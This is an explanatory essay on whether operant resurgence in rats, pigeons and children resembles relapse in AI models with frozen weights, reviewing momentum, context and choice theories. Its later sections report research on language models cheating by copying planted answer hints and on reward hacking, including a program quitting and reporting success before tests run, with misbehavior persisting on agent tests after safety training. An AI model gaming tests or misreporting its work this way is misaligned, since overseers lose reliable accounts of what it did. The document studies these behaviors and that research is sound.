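# Whether operant resurgence is a good analogy for AI models with frozen weights

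## The resurgence experiment and what it means for weights to be frozen

Operant resurgence is the return of an old behavior that is no longer rewarded when the behavior that replaced it also stops being rewarded. Behavior analysts, who study how an action's consequences change its frequency, have observed it in pigeons, rats and people. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes a second lever deliver the food instead, and the rat switches to it. When the second lever also stops delivering food, the rat starts pressing the first one again, even though that lever has delivered nothing for days.

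Therapists care about the effect because some treatments follow the same pattern. *Context Change Explains Resurgence After the Extinction of Operant Behavior* (Trask, Schepers and Bouton, 2015) gives the example of children who learn to ask an adult for help instead of screaming. The screaming can come back once the adults stop rewarding the requests. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (Romani, 2025) reports that clinical researchers have seen resurgence in up to 76% of cases in which therapists made the reward for the new behavior scarcer.

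Developers of AI language models often do something that looks similar when they find that a model cheats, train it to do the honest thing instead, and release it. Suppose a model used to answer exam questions by copying hints in the prompt, and its developers then rewarded it for working the answers out. After release, it gets questions that are too hard for it, and its worked answers are repeatedly wrong. Will it go back to copying hints, as the rat goes back to the old lever? The rat can learn from every failed press, but most AI models don't learn this way while in use, because their weights, the numbers that determine their behavior, stay fixed, or "frozen", after release. Whether resurgence is a good analogy depends on what produces it in animals and whether a model with frozen weights has any counterpart to that.

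### The three phases

*Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) defines resurgence as an increase in a suppressed target behavior after conditions worsen for a more recently rewarded alternative. Its experiment with 49 rats illustrates the standard procedure.

In the first phase, which lasted 25 daily sessions of 30 minutes, rats received food pellets for pressing one lever, the target behavior. The pellets came on a variable-interval schedule, meaning that a press produced food only after a waiting time that varied around an average of 10 seconds. By the end of this phase, the rats pressed about 47 times a minute. In the second phase, which lasted 13 sessions, that lever produced nothing, and pressing a second lever, the replacement behavior, produced food on the same schedule. Pressing on the old lever fell to a low rate. In the third phase,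 neither lever produced food. Ten of the rats had received food for pressing the new lever in every session of the second phase, and their pressing on the old lever rose significantly in the first session of the third. The other rats went through versions of the second phase that the experimenters had designed to weaken this effect.

Reinforcement, or reward in everyday language, is a consequence that makes a behavior more frequent, such as food for a hungry rat. Extinction means both ending the reward for a behavior and the decline in that behavior that follows. A penalty is a negative consequence, such as a shock or a fine. The standard resurgence experiment has no penalty; pressing the old lever just stops producing a reward.

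In *Extinction-Induced Resurgence* (1985), the psychologist Robert Epstein proposed the general principle that when a recently rewarded behavior is no longer rewarded in some situation, behaviors that were rewarded earlier in similar circumstances tend to return. He called the principle "purely descriptive" and said that it did not explain why the old behavior returns. He also thought the effect was useful. A person whose doorknob will not turn twists harder, pushes, pounds on the door and shouts, and one of these may work. He suggested in passing that artificial intelligence programs might fail as models of human intelligence because they neglected this side of behavior. The worry here is that AI models might have too much of it.

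### Why a third lever matters

A rise in the old behavior proves little by itself. Animals' behavior generally becomes more variable when food stops, so a rat that returns to an old lever might only be trying everything within reach. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, describe a classic demonstration in which Antonitis gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a 50-centimeter slot. The rats settled on a narrow stretch of the slot while food kept coming, and their pokes spread out again when it stopped.

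Researchers therefore add a control lever or key that has never produced a reward. Epstein's pigeons had three keys. At first, pecking the right key earned food. Then only pecking the center key did, and by the tenth hour-long session of that arrangement, one bird had stopped pecking the right key. Then all food stopped. The bird kept pecking the center key for about 40 minutes. As that pecking began to fall off, it turned to the right key and pecked it nearly 900 times in the last 20 minutes. It pecked the left key, which had never earned food, 7 times in the whole hour. Three other birds showed the same effect. The birds' history with the right key can explain so large a difference between two keys that were equally useless at the time, whereas general agitation cannot.

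Experiments with people often give less clear results. Benavides and colleagues cite work by Cox and others in which people pressed the control buttons at least as much as the target. Romani's experiment with three children had a target button and a replacement button but no control. One of the children, a 14-year-old boy, pressed both buttons more when neither earned rewards than when only the replacement did. His presses on the target rose from 0.24 to 42.2 a minute, and his presses on the replacement rose from 22.4 to 60.7. Some of the apparent resurgence may have been a general increase in pressing.

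### Other ways a suppressed behavior comes back

Resurgence is easy to confuse with several related effects, because in each of them a behavior that had died down reappears. The effects differ in the change that brings the behavior back.

Renewal follows a change of surroundings. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes rats that pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then went through 20 extinction sessions in which the lever delivered nothing. Some of the rats spent those sessions in a different chamber. When those rats returned to the original chamber, they pressed about as fast as they had at the start of extinction, even though the lever still delivered no drug.

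Spontaneous recovery is the return of an extinguished behavior, and it requires only the passage of time. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) cites an experiment in which students clicked to shoot at vehicles in a computer game. They clicked more than 100 times a minute while their shots destroyed the vehicles, and fewer than 20 times a minute once the shots stopped working. After a 48-hour break, they clicked more than 40 times a minute, although the shots still had no effect.

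Reinstatement is the return of an extinguished response after the original consequence is delivered on its own. In Bouton's standard example, a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, then hears the tone alone until it stops reacting. If the experimenter later gives a few shocks without the tone, the tone frightens the rat again the next day. Free food can revive lever pressing in the same way. Addiction researchers use the word more loosely, for almost any return of drug seeking, as *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* (2018) points out.

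Reacquisition is relearning, because the behavior is reinforced again or the signal is again followed by its outcome. It is often faster than the original learning. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal and then lost the habit relearned it faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. But Bouton also reports cases, mostly after long extinction, in which relearning took longer than the original learning.

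Outside the laboratory, these causes occur together. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues tested two of them, separately and combined, with 80 students in four groups. One group waited 48 hours before the test, one lost the reward for its replacement behavior, one had both changes, and one had neither. Over the four test trials, the delay and the lost reward each brought back the old behavior, and the two together brought back more of it than either alone. A released AI model is nearly always in a situation like the combined group's, because it works on prompts unlike those in its training and some of its tasks fail. If it then cheats, renewal is as good a first guess as resurgence.

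These returns tend to be short, except in reacquisition. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (2025) argues that the rise in problem behavior during treatment passes if the therapist continues the treatment. Romani's 14-year-old stopped pressing the target button after five sessions.

### Weights, context and memory

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses in that computation. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on fewer examples. Developers can fine-tune a model by showing it good answers and adjusting the weights to make such answers more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training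 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, give an example close to the exam case above. They first trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted cue, such as a statement that a researcher at MIT had given the answer as E. Then they tried to train the habit out. In one of their methods, called GRPO, the model wrote four answers to each question and earned +1 for the true option and −1 for the planted one. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group:

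A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one answer, μ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and A is the "advantage", which determines how far and in which direction the weights move. If three answers are right and one follows the cue, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the one that follows the cue gets about −1.73. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't move the weights.

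This differs from the rat experiment in two ways. First, this single score rewards the replacement, ends the reward for the target and penalizes the target, while the animal experiment keeps these three steps separate. Second, the reward is a number that affects the model only when the training program uses it to adjust the weights. After release nobody runs that program, so a wrong answer doesn't change the weights.

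Companies have reasons to keep a released model's weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies loss of certification as the main drawback of letting the model keep learning. Its test results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights, so they no longer describe the model once those weights change.

A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one moment to the next, because its input changes. Its context is the text it can read when it produces an output. For an animal, "context" means the surroundings and signals present. An error message in the model's context can alter its next answer without changing any weights, and the effect ends when the message is removed. Some systems also store notes from past tasks and paste them into the context later. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from The Memory Company, pairs frozen models with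 a store of this kind, which turns each finished task into short written rules. The models' success rates rose as the store filled, while the same models without it stayed level. Whether a product learns in use can therefore have different answers for its weights, the text in its context and its stored memories.

Not all models have frozen weights. *In-Cell Learning* itself describes models that update their own weights in sequence after release, and the "fast weight" models in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) change some of their weights with every piece of text they process.

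### Why anyone suspects a resemblance

The suspicion comes from a worry about what remains after training. In animals, there is strong evidence that extinction suppresses the original learning without erasing it. Bouton cites rats that lost a learned fear after about 20 trials without shock. Even after about 60 more of these trials, the fear returned when the surroundings changed.

Some AI safety researchers suspect something similar in models. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed as an account of human values, describes values as learned influences on decisions, activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, finds it rewarding, and becomes more inclined toward the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend. If training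 forms such influences in a model, a penalty for cheating might add an influence against cheating without removing the older influence toward it. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner imagines an AI that has learned through penalties not to kill people, and argues that even a strong prohibition of this kind would be fragile.

There is also some direct evidence, though it is weaker than it first looks. A study by He and colleagues measured how often a planted cue turned a correct answer into the planted wrong one. In the larger of their two models, GRPO cut that rate from 70.3% to 6.6%, and fine-tuning on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating then raised it to 12.4%. But the same model had followed the cue 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so part of the rise could be a drift back toward an ordinary weakness for hints. *Consistency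 Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that after a short run of harmless fine-tuning, cue following rose in every model that had been through suppression training, but also in the original model. Once that increase was subtracted, no method tested on the Gemma model showed a relapse distinguishable from chance. The original model serves as a control, as the left key did in Epstein's experiment, and without it the increase would have looked like a real relapse.

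### What makes an analogy good

Even a real return of cheating would not settle whether resurgence is a good analogy, because similar outcomes are a poor guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with swans and line segments. "Has the same color as" and "is congruent with" obey the same logical rules, but if swans of the same color gather together, that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the features two cases share be causally connected to the feature one hopes to carry over, and that the essential causes in the familiar case not be known to be missing from the new one.

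The encyclopedia describes her causal condition as somewhat too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve resemblances between lightning and laboratory electricity, guessed that pointed metal would attract both, and called for an experiment to find out, all without knowing a common cause. His example is a fair defense of using resurgence to think of experiments on AI models. But predicting how a model will behave, or choosing a training method, based on what rats do requires the cause of resurgence to be present in the model, not just a similar-looking outcome.

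Epstein's principle names no cause, and Trask and colleagues describe three competing explanations of why the old behavior returns.

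## How ending one reward brings back an older behavior

The oldest explanation that Trask and colleagues describe came from Leitenberg and two coworkers, who suggested in 1970 that a rat busy pressing the new lever in the second phase rarely tries the old one, so it never learns that the old one no longer earns food. But rats do try the old lever, and often. In one experiment, the rats that later showed strong resurgence had pressed it an average of 597 times in the first session of the second phase alone, without earning a pellet. In another, food for the new lever slowed the decline of pressing on the old one, so these rats got more practice at unrewarded pressing than rats in plain extinction, and they still showed resurgence. Too little of this practice may play a part when the new behavior earns food at a very high rate, but it can't be the main cause.

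Momentum and context remain from that list of explanations, and a newer one treats resurgence as a choice between two options. The three differ on what a rat has to detect when the new lever stops producing rewards, and therefore on what to look for in an AI model.

### Behavioral momentum

Behavioral momentum theory borrows from Newton. A heavy object is hard to stop, and a behavior with a rich history of reward is supposed to be hard to disrupt in the same way. In the metaphor as *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* presents it, the rate of reward is the mass, the rate of responding is the velocity, and momentum is the product of the two. Shahan and Sweeney extended the theory to resurgence in 2011, and Nevin and Shahan later adapted their equation for practitioners:

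B_t / B_0 = 10^( −t(c + dr + pR_a) / (r + R_a)^0.5 )

B_0 is the rate of the target behavior before extinction, and B_t is its rate after a time t in extinction, usually counted in sessions. The first bracket contains the forces that disrupt the behavior. The constant c is the effect of breaking the link between the behavior and its reward. The term dr is the effect of the change in conditions when the usual rewards disappear, and it grows with r, the rate at which the behavior used to earn reward. The term pR_a is the disruption caused by the replacement's reward, which arrives at the rate R_a. The constants d and p weight these two effects. The second bracket is the mass, which contains all the reward the animal has had in that setting, whichever behavior earned it.

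R_a therefore appears twice, with opposite effects. Food from the new lever interferes with pressing the old one, but it also strengthens everything the rat does in that chamber, including pressing the old lever. When the food stops, pR_a drops to zero and the interference ends. The strengthening remains because it reflects past reward, so the rat returns to pressing the old lever. The rat doesn't have to recognize or compare anything for this to happen.

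The equation depends on how much reward the replacement earned and for how long. Several experiments varied how that reward was spread over the second phase, and their results don't fit the equation. Trask and colleagues describe an experiment by Schepers and Bouton with three groups of rats. The first group could earn food from the new lever about every 10 seconds in every session. The second had the same schedule in odd-numbered sessions and no food in even-numbered ones. The third could earn food about every 17.5 seconds throughout, which matched the second group's average. When all food stopped, the first and third groups went back to the old lever, but the second did not.

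The original momentum model uses the rate of reward in the last session before the test. The alternating rats finished on the rich schedule, so they should have behaved like the first group. Sweeney and Shahan had suggested using the average rate instead, but then the alternating rats should have behaved like the third group. Schepers and Bouton also tested the order of rewards, giving some rats a schedule that went from rich to lean over eight sessions and others the reverse. Going from rich to lean eliminated resurgence, while the reverse order only weakened it. Neither version of the model can produce both results.

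### A change of context

Bouton and his colleagues regard resurgence as a special case of renewal in which the food is part of the context that changes. Pellets keep arriving throughout the second phase, and the rat learns to leave the old lever alone while they do. When the pellets stop, the rat is effectively in a new context, where it hasn't learned to leave that lever alone. On this account, the rat only has to notice that the delivery of pellets has changed, without working out which lever is more likely to produce food.

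This account and the momentum model disagree about whether the kind of food matters, and Bouton and Trask (2015) tested them on this point in *Role of the discriminative properties of the reinforcer in resurgence*. Twenty-four rats earned one kind of pellet, grain or sugar, from the old lever and the other kind from the new lever. During the test, neither lever delivered food. One group received no pellets. Another received free pellets of the kind the new lever had delivered, about every 30 seconds, as often as that lever's schedule had made them available. A third received free pellets of the old lever's kind at the same rate. The momentum equation has no term for the type of food, so it predicts that either kind of free pellet would keep the rats off the old lever.

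Only one kind did. The table gives presses on the old lever per minute.

| Free pellets during the test | Last 5 minutes of treatment | First 5 minutes of test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| The old lever's kind | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| The new lever's kind | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The experiment was small, and the difference between the groups' changes fell just short of statistical significance over the first 15 minutes of the test, though it was significant over the first five. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if any food would suppress the old behavior, because the pellets that suppressed it were the ones present while the rats were learning to stop pressing the old lever.

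Bouton and Trask then removed the second lever. Rats learned to press a single lever for one kind of pellet, then went through eight sessions in which pressing produced nothing. During those sessions, half of the rats received free pellets of the other kind. When the free pellets stopped, these rats pressed more, while the rats that had gone through plain extinction did not. This closely resembled resurgence, even though there was no replacement behavior that could lose its reward. The context account easily explains this result. An account based on a choice between two behaviors needs an extra assumption, perhaps that the rats had come to treat waiting at the food cup as the alternative.

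Food can even counteract the effect of changing chambers. In experiments that Trask and colleagues summarize, rats learned to press for one kind of pellet in one chamber, then stopped pressing in another, where they received free pellets of a second kind. They pressed again when they returned to the first chamber, but less if they also received the second kind of pellet there. Receiving the first kind had no such effect.

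The context account's weakness is that it doesn't quantify how different two patterns of food delivery must be before a rat treats them as different contexts. It also has trouble explaining some results. Going from a pellet every 10 seconds to none should be a bigger change than going from one every 30 seconds to none, yet one comparison found similar resurgence after both. Trask and colleagues concede that this result is difficult for both the context account and momentum theory.

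### A choice between two values

Shahan, who had helped to build the momentum model, later developed a rival to it. Shahan and Craig (2016), in *Resurgence as Choice*, proposed that resurgence comes from the ordinary process by which animals divide their behavior between sources of reward. The starting point is the matching law, a long-standing finding that animals choose an option about as often as its share of the total value on offer. *How do animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time?* gives the rule for two options, X and Y:

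P_X = V_X / (V_X + V_Y)

P_X is the probability of choosing X, and V_X and V_Y are the values of the two options. If X is worth twice as much as Y, the animal chooses X two-thirds of the time.

The values have to come from the animal's past. Shahan and colleagues set out the current version of the theory, Resurgence as Choice in Context, or RaC2. It first gives every session a weight:

w_x = (1 / t_x^c) / Σ(1 / t_i^c)

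Here w_x is the weight of session x, and t_x is how long ago that session was, counting the current session as 1, the one before it as 2, and so on. The denominator sums over all the sessions, so the weights add up to 1. The exponent c controls how steeply the weights fall as sessions get older. It equals λr + 1, where r is the running average rate of reward for the behavior and λ is a constant estimated from the data. The weights therefore fall more steeply for a behavior with a higher average rate of reward.

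The value of a behavior is the weighted average of what it has paid:

V = Σ(w_x R_x)

R_x is the rate of reward from that behavior in session x. The target and replacement behaviors have separate values, V_T and V_Alt.

A simplified example shows why this produces resurgence. In it, c is 1 for both behaviors, and a rat divides its presses between two levers in proportion to their values. The rat has four sessions in which the old lever gives 6 pellets a minute, then four in which only the new lever gives 6 a minute, then a test in which neither gives any.

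In session 8, the last treatment session, the four sessions that rewarded the old lever are at t = 5, 6, 7 and 8. Their fractions, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and 1/8, add up to 0.635, and the fractions for all eight sessions add up to 2.718. The old lever's value is therefore 6 × 0.635 / 2.718, or about 1.40. One session later, the same four sessions are at t = 6 to 9. Their fractions add up to 0.546, out of a total of 2.829, and the value is about 1.16.

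| | Last treatment session | First test session |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the old lever | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| Value of the new lever | 4.60 | 2.72 |
| Old lever's share of total value | 23% | 30% |

The old lever's share has gone up even though its value has fallen, because recent memories fade fastest under this rule. The latest session with food at the new lever goes from t = 1 to t = 2, which halves its fraction. The latest session with food at the old lever goes from t = 5 to t = 6, which reduces its fraction by only a sixth. In the second test session, the old lever's share rises again, to 34%.

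A simpler memory would not produce resurgence. Suppose the rat kept a running average for each lever and moved both averages halfway toward the latest result after every session. In the test both results are zero, so both averages halve and the old lever's share stays the same. Resurgence depends on the particular way the weights on past sessions fall with age, so a system with a record of past rewards will not necessarily show it.

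The same weighting rule implies that an old preference should return after a rest, as it does in animals, because the difference between five days ago and one day ago matters less after a few more days. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025) report in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time* that the rule has predicted such recoveries well for gaps of less than 48 hours, but that earlier results over longer gaps did not fit it. The rule is probably a fair approximation over a few days but a poor guide over weeks.

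### How the current theory uses context

The example leaves out part of RaC2. The full equation for the target's rate is:

B_T = k V_T / (V_T + d1 V_Alt + d0 / A)

B_T is the number of target responses per minute, and k is a constant that converts values into response rates. The equation for the replacement's rate has the same denominator, but its numerator is k d1 V_Alt. A is how strongly the available rewards stir the animal to act, and it equals a(V_T + V_Alt), where a is another fitted constant. In the example, the total value drops from 6 to about 3.9 when the food stops, so A also drops, which raises d0 / A and lowers both response rates. This is how the theory explains why a rat turns to the old lever and then stops responding on both.

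The terms d1 and d0 bring in the idea behind the context account, that food is also a signal. While the new lever pays, its pellets signal that the old lever won't, and d1 measures how strongly this tips the rat toward the new lever. When the new lever pays nothing, the lack of pellets can signal that neither lever will pay, and d0 measures how strongly this tips the rat toward not pressing at all. Rats have to learn both signals:

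d1 = d_m (1 − e^(−x_on))

d0 = d_m (1 − e^(−x_off))

Here x_on is the number of sessions with food for the replacement behavior, x_off is the number without it, and d_m is the maximum that both terms approach. If a rat has always found food at the new lever, x_off is zero, so d0 is also zero when the test begins. The rat has learned that the old lever gives no food while the new one does, but it has had no chance to learn that the old lever also gives none when the new one stops.

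In the choice account, the rat must register how much food each behavior produced in the current session and add that to a record of earlier sessions. In RaC2, it must also treat the presence or absence of food as a signal. The momentum model requires considerably less, only that a source of interference disappear.

### Sessions without reward as a treatment

If rats go back to the old lever partly because they have never learned what a lack of food means, teaching them this should make them return to it less. Contingency discrimination training tries to teach them by including sessions in the second phase in which neither lever produces food. Earlier studies always made the sessions with food ("on") and without it ("off") equally long. Therapists would rather keep off sessions short, because a child's polite request, for example, goes unanswered during them. The 49-rat experiment by Shahan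 and colleagues tested how short off sessions can be.

In the 13 sessions of the second phase, one group had only on sessions. The other four groups alternated 30-minute on sessions with six off sessions, whose length depended on the group. Every group finished with an on session, and then all food stopped for seven sessions. The last column of the table compares old-lever pressing in the first of these seven sessions with old-lever pressing in the final on session.

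| Group | Rats | Length of each off session | Total time off | Old-lever pressing when all food stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10 | none | 0 minutes | Rose |
| Short | 10 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Rose, to a level not significantly below the always-on group |
| Medium | 10 | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | Rose, but to a significantly lower level than in the always-on group |
| Escalating | 9 | 5 minutes at first, 30 by the end | 105 minutes | No significant rise |
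| Equal | 10 | 30 minutes | 180 minutes | No significant rise |

Shahan and colleagues conclude that the equal and escalating schedules eliminated resurgence. But with nine or ten rats in a group, they could have missed a small effect, and some rats in these groups did press the old lever more, mostly in the first 10 minutes. Overall, the rats clearly returned to the old lever less when the average off session was longer, though the benefit of each extra minute shrank as the sessions got longer. It is unclear whether the escalation itself helped, because the escalating group's off sessions averaged 17.5 minutes, slightly more than the medium group's 15, and that difference alone may explain why it did better.

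During treatment, rats in most of the alternating groups pressed the old lever faster in off sessions than in on sessions. But over the whole second phase, the five groups didn't differ significantly in total presses on it. The alternating rats pressed the new lever less in total, since pressing it was rewarded in only 7 of the 13 sessions. They slowed down when the rewards stopped and returned to high rates when the rewards resumed, which is what a therapist would want from a child whose requests sometimes can't be met.

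RaC2 fits these results well, accounting for 94% of the variation in 205 data points with five fitted constants. The estimated ceiling on the learned signals, d_m, was 2.70 for the always-on rats and 10.30 for the equal group. The researchers set the other groups' ceilings on a straight line between these two values according to the ratio of off time to on time, because animals' ability to discriminate a sound had improved in the same way in an earlier experiment. The equations also fit an earlier finding that three cycles of on and off sessions are enough for a large benefit and that further cycles add little, since d0 reaches 95% of its ceiling after three off sessions.

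Still, Shahan and colleagues fitted the model's constants to the same data it then described, which is an easier test than predicting a new experiment. The model also underestimated how much the short group's behavior swung between on and off sessions and overestimated the swings in the equal group.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between the choice and context accounts, because RaC2 adopted the context account's idea that food acts as a signal. It does add to the evidence against the original momentum model, which predicts about the same amount of resurgence in all five groups because they had the same rich schedule in their last session before the test.

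### Longer treatment and larger cuts

Continuing the treatment for longer helps much less. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which rats had 4, 12 or 36 sessions of reward for the new behavior, and the three groups showed similar resurgence. According to Shahan and colleagues, tightly controlled animal experiments can detect a benefit from longer treatment, but the benefit is too small to matter in the clinic, and two clinical studies supported this.

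Newer evidence comes from children treated for severe destructive behavior, such as aggression or self-injury. In *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pooled four experiments on changes that should reduce resurgence if the momentum model is right. One experiment rewarded the destructive behavior less often before treatment, another rewarded the child's requests less often during treatment, a third tripled the number of treatment sessions, and the fourth combined all three changes. Every child went through two versions of the procedure, one with the change and one without, in rooms of different colors. Therapists then stopped rewarding requests, as might happen at home when a child asks for a tablet whose battery is dead.

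In the 21 cases with appreciable resurgence, resurgence fell most with less frequent reward before treatment and with the combined approach, measured relative to each child's behavior at the start. Tripling the treatment and making its rewards less frequent each had a smaller effect alone. This is discouraging for therapists, because most of a behavior's rewards have usually come before they meet the child.

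The simplified choice example partly explains why longer treatment helps less than one might hope. With eight sessions of reward for the new lever instead of four, the old lever's share of value rises from 12% to 16% when the food stops. With sixteen, it rises from 6% to 8%. Each halving of the old lever's share takes twice as many sessions as the one before, and the share still jumps by nearly a third every time the food stops. The example captures these diminishing returns, but it overstates the benefit of longer treatment compared with the results from rats given 4, 12 and 36 sessions.

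The size of the cut in reward matters more consistently. Bouton and Trask gave four groups of eight rats food from the new lever, with each group fed about every 30, 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and then stopped the food. Only the two groups that had been fed most often returned to the old lever. The old behavior can also return when rats keep some of the reward for the replacement behavior, and it increases exponentially with the size of the cut.

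All three accounts allow for this, since a larger cut removes more interference, changes the surroundings more, and takes more value from the replacement. The finding therefore isn't evidence for one account over the others. It also doesn't mean that therapists should reward the replacement sparingly from the start. Shahan and colleagues point out that leaner reward tends to leave more of the old behavior in place during treatment, which is why the later rise looks smaller. Bouton and Trask's four groups didn't differ in this way, but their richest schedule was already fairly lean.

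It is safer to reward the replacement behavior frequently at first and then reduce the reward gradually. Trask and colleagues describe rats whose food was reduced from about once every 20 seconds to about once every 120 seconds over several sessions. These rats showed less resurgence than rats kept at the higher rate. The old behavior can still increase slightly during the reduction, while the replacement is still being rewarded.

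### What an analogue would need

To show resurgence for the same reasons animals do, a system needs a stored history, a signal that reward has stopped, and a process that changes its behavior in response to that signal.

The history has to preserve the old behavior and some effect of its having been rewarded. The behavior that returns in animals is often recognizably the one they first learned. Trask and colleagues cite an experiment in which food had been available for the target behavior at fixed intervals. Animals on such schedules typically respond slowly after each reward and speed up as the next one comes due, and that rhythm returned when the target behavior resurged. More responding in the first phase also leads to more resurgence later. The accounts differ over what is preserved. In the momentum model it is the strength of the behavior, in the context account it is a habit of pressing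 plus a later lesson about when not to press, and in the choice account it is a record of what reward each behavior brought and when.

The system has to receive a signal that the reward has ended while it is acting. For a hungry rat the signal is clear, because a pellet either drops or doesn't. Lieving and Lattal, cited by Trask and colleagues, found that free food during the test can prevent resurgence even though neither lever works, so a failed press is not enough by itself to cause resurgence. On the context account, any noticeable difference from the conditions of treatment might serve as the signal. The choice account is stricter, because the system must be able to tell which behavior is no longer rewarded.

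The accounts differ most on the process, and the difference bears directly on frozen weights. If the context account is right, a rat can have finished learning before the test begins. It has learned to press the lever and to hold back while pellets are arriving. When the pellets stop, the old behavior returns because the rat's input has changed, with no new learning. A system whose learning had been switched off could do the same. If the choice account is right, the rat has to record that the latest session brought no pellets and revise the two values, so a system with fixed weights could show resurgence for that reason only if it kept an up-to-date record of its rewards outside its weights.

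## A fixed model that receives no feedback

The simplest case is a model with frozen weights that never finds out whether its answers were right. Suppose the model that learned to work out exam answers instead of copying hints gets each question in a fresh conversation, with no grade, no error message and no record of earlier questions. It gets 500 answers in a row wrong. Can those failures make it more likely to copy the hint in question 501?

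Earlier failures can't change how a fixed model answers if it receives no feedback, because no information about them reaches the computation that produces the next answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) writes a language model as a conditional distribution, π(y | x; φ), where y is the output, x is the prompt, and φ stands for settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The weights determine π. If the weights, prompt and settings stay the same, the probability of each possible output does too, whether the question comes first or after 500 failures.

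Let p(a | x) be the probability that the model shows behavior a when it reads input x. The input includes everything in the model's context, such as the system prompt, a set of instructions that usually comes before the user's text and that the user often can't see. The overall rate of the behavior is then:

R = Σ D(x) p(a | x)

D(x) is the share of requests that have input x, and the sum runs over all inputs. With frozen weights and fixed settings, every p(a | x) is constant, so R can change only if D changes, meaning that people send the model a different mix of requests.

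### A relapse without learning

Suppose a model shows the target behavior in 1% of chat requests and in 20% of agent tasks, in which it uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to do a job. At first, 95% of its work is chat:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

Its users then discover that it is good at agent tasks, and the mix becomes half and half:

0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.5%

The target behavior is now more than five times as common. On a chart of weekly incidents, this would look like a relapse, although the model is exactly as likely as before to misbehave on any given request.

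The pattern over time would differ from resurgence. A rat that goes back to the old lever stops pressing it after a few sessions, because pressing still earns no reward. The fixed model's rate stays at 10.5% for as long as the mix of requests stays the same, and returns to 1.95% as soon as the old mix returns. The rate cannot exceed 20% with any mix of these two kinds of request.

A change in question difficulty would be harder to recognize. The exam model may be more likely to copy a hint when a question looks hard, because of its training. If its users move on to harder questions, its worked answers fail more often and it copies more hints. As in the rat experiment, the replacement behavior stops working and the old one comes back, but here the harder questions cause both the failures and the copying. To test whether failures themselves lead to copying, one could give the model the same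 hard question before and after a long run of failures, each time in a fresh conversation. A model without feedback will copy the hint with the same probability both times.

### Renewal is the closer parallel

The animal effect most like this one is renewal, the return of a suppressed behavior when the surroundings change. Trask and colleagues distinguish three forms, named after the places where the animal learns the behavior, stops it and is tested. In ABA renewal, rats start pressing again when they return to their original chamber. In ABC renewal, they start again in a new, third chamber. In AAB renewal, they learn and stop in the same chamber, then start again in a new one. In the last two forms, the rat only has to leave the chamber where it learned to stop, not return to the one where pressing was rewarded. If a model's suppression worked the same way, the old behavior could appear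 on kinds of input that played no part in teaching it.

The choice account of resurgence doesn't apply to a fixed model, because the model keeps no record of past rewards. For the same reason, its old preferences can't recover during a rest, as an animal's can. If nobody uses the model for a month, its output probabilities stay the same.

The context account fits a fixed model better, since it needs only a change in the input and no learning during the test. But it doesn't predict resurgence here either, because the end of reward doesn't change the model's input. The rat could see that the pellets had stopped, whereas the model's input never included its rewards, even in training.

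A fixed model could return to an old behavior if the text it reads showed whether the new behavior was succeeding or failing. An error message is part of the input x, and p(a | x) can be higher for inputs with error messages than for inputs without them. Training could produce this difference if it suppressed the old behavior mainly on inputs where the new behavior was working. The old behavior would then return when the new one stopped working, with no change to the weights, for roughly the reason the context account gives. Under the choice account, resurgence would still require a running record of results.

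### Evidence that suppression depends on the input

This matters because there are signs that training doesn't suppress a behavior equally on every input. In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that fine-tuned language models could regain abilities they seemed to have lost when the researchers made the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating it into another language. The same method recovered harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

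*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, provides a more direct demonstration. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers described the cheats in the models' prompts or in documents added to their training. One cheat made a program quit and report success before the tests could run. Reinforcement learning rewarded these cheats, and the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming tests. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training, using human preferences and chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests.

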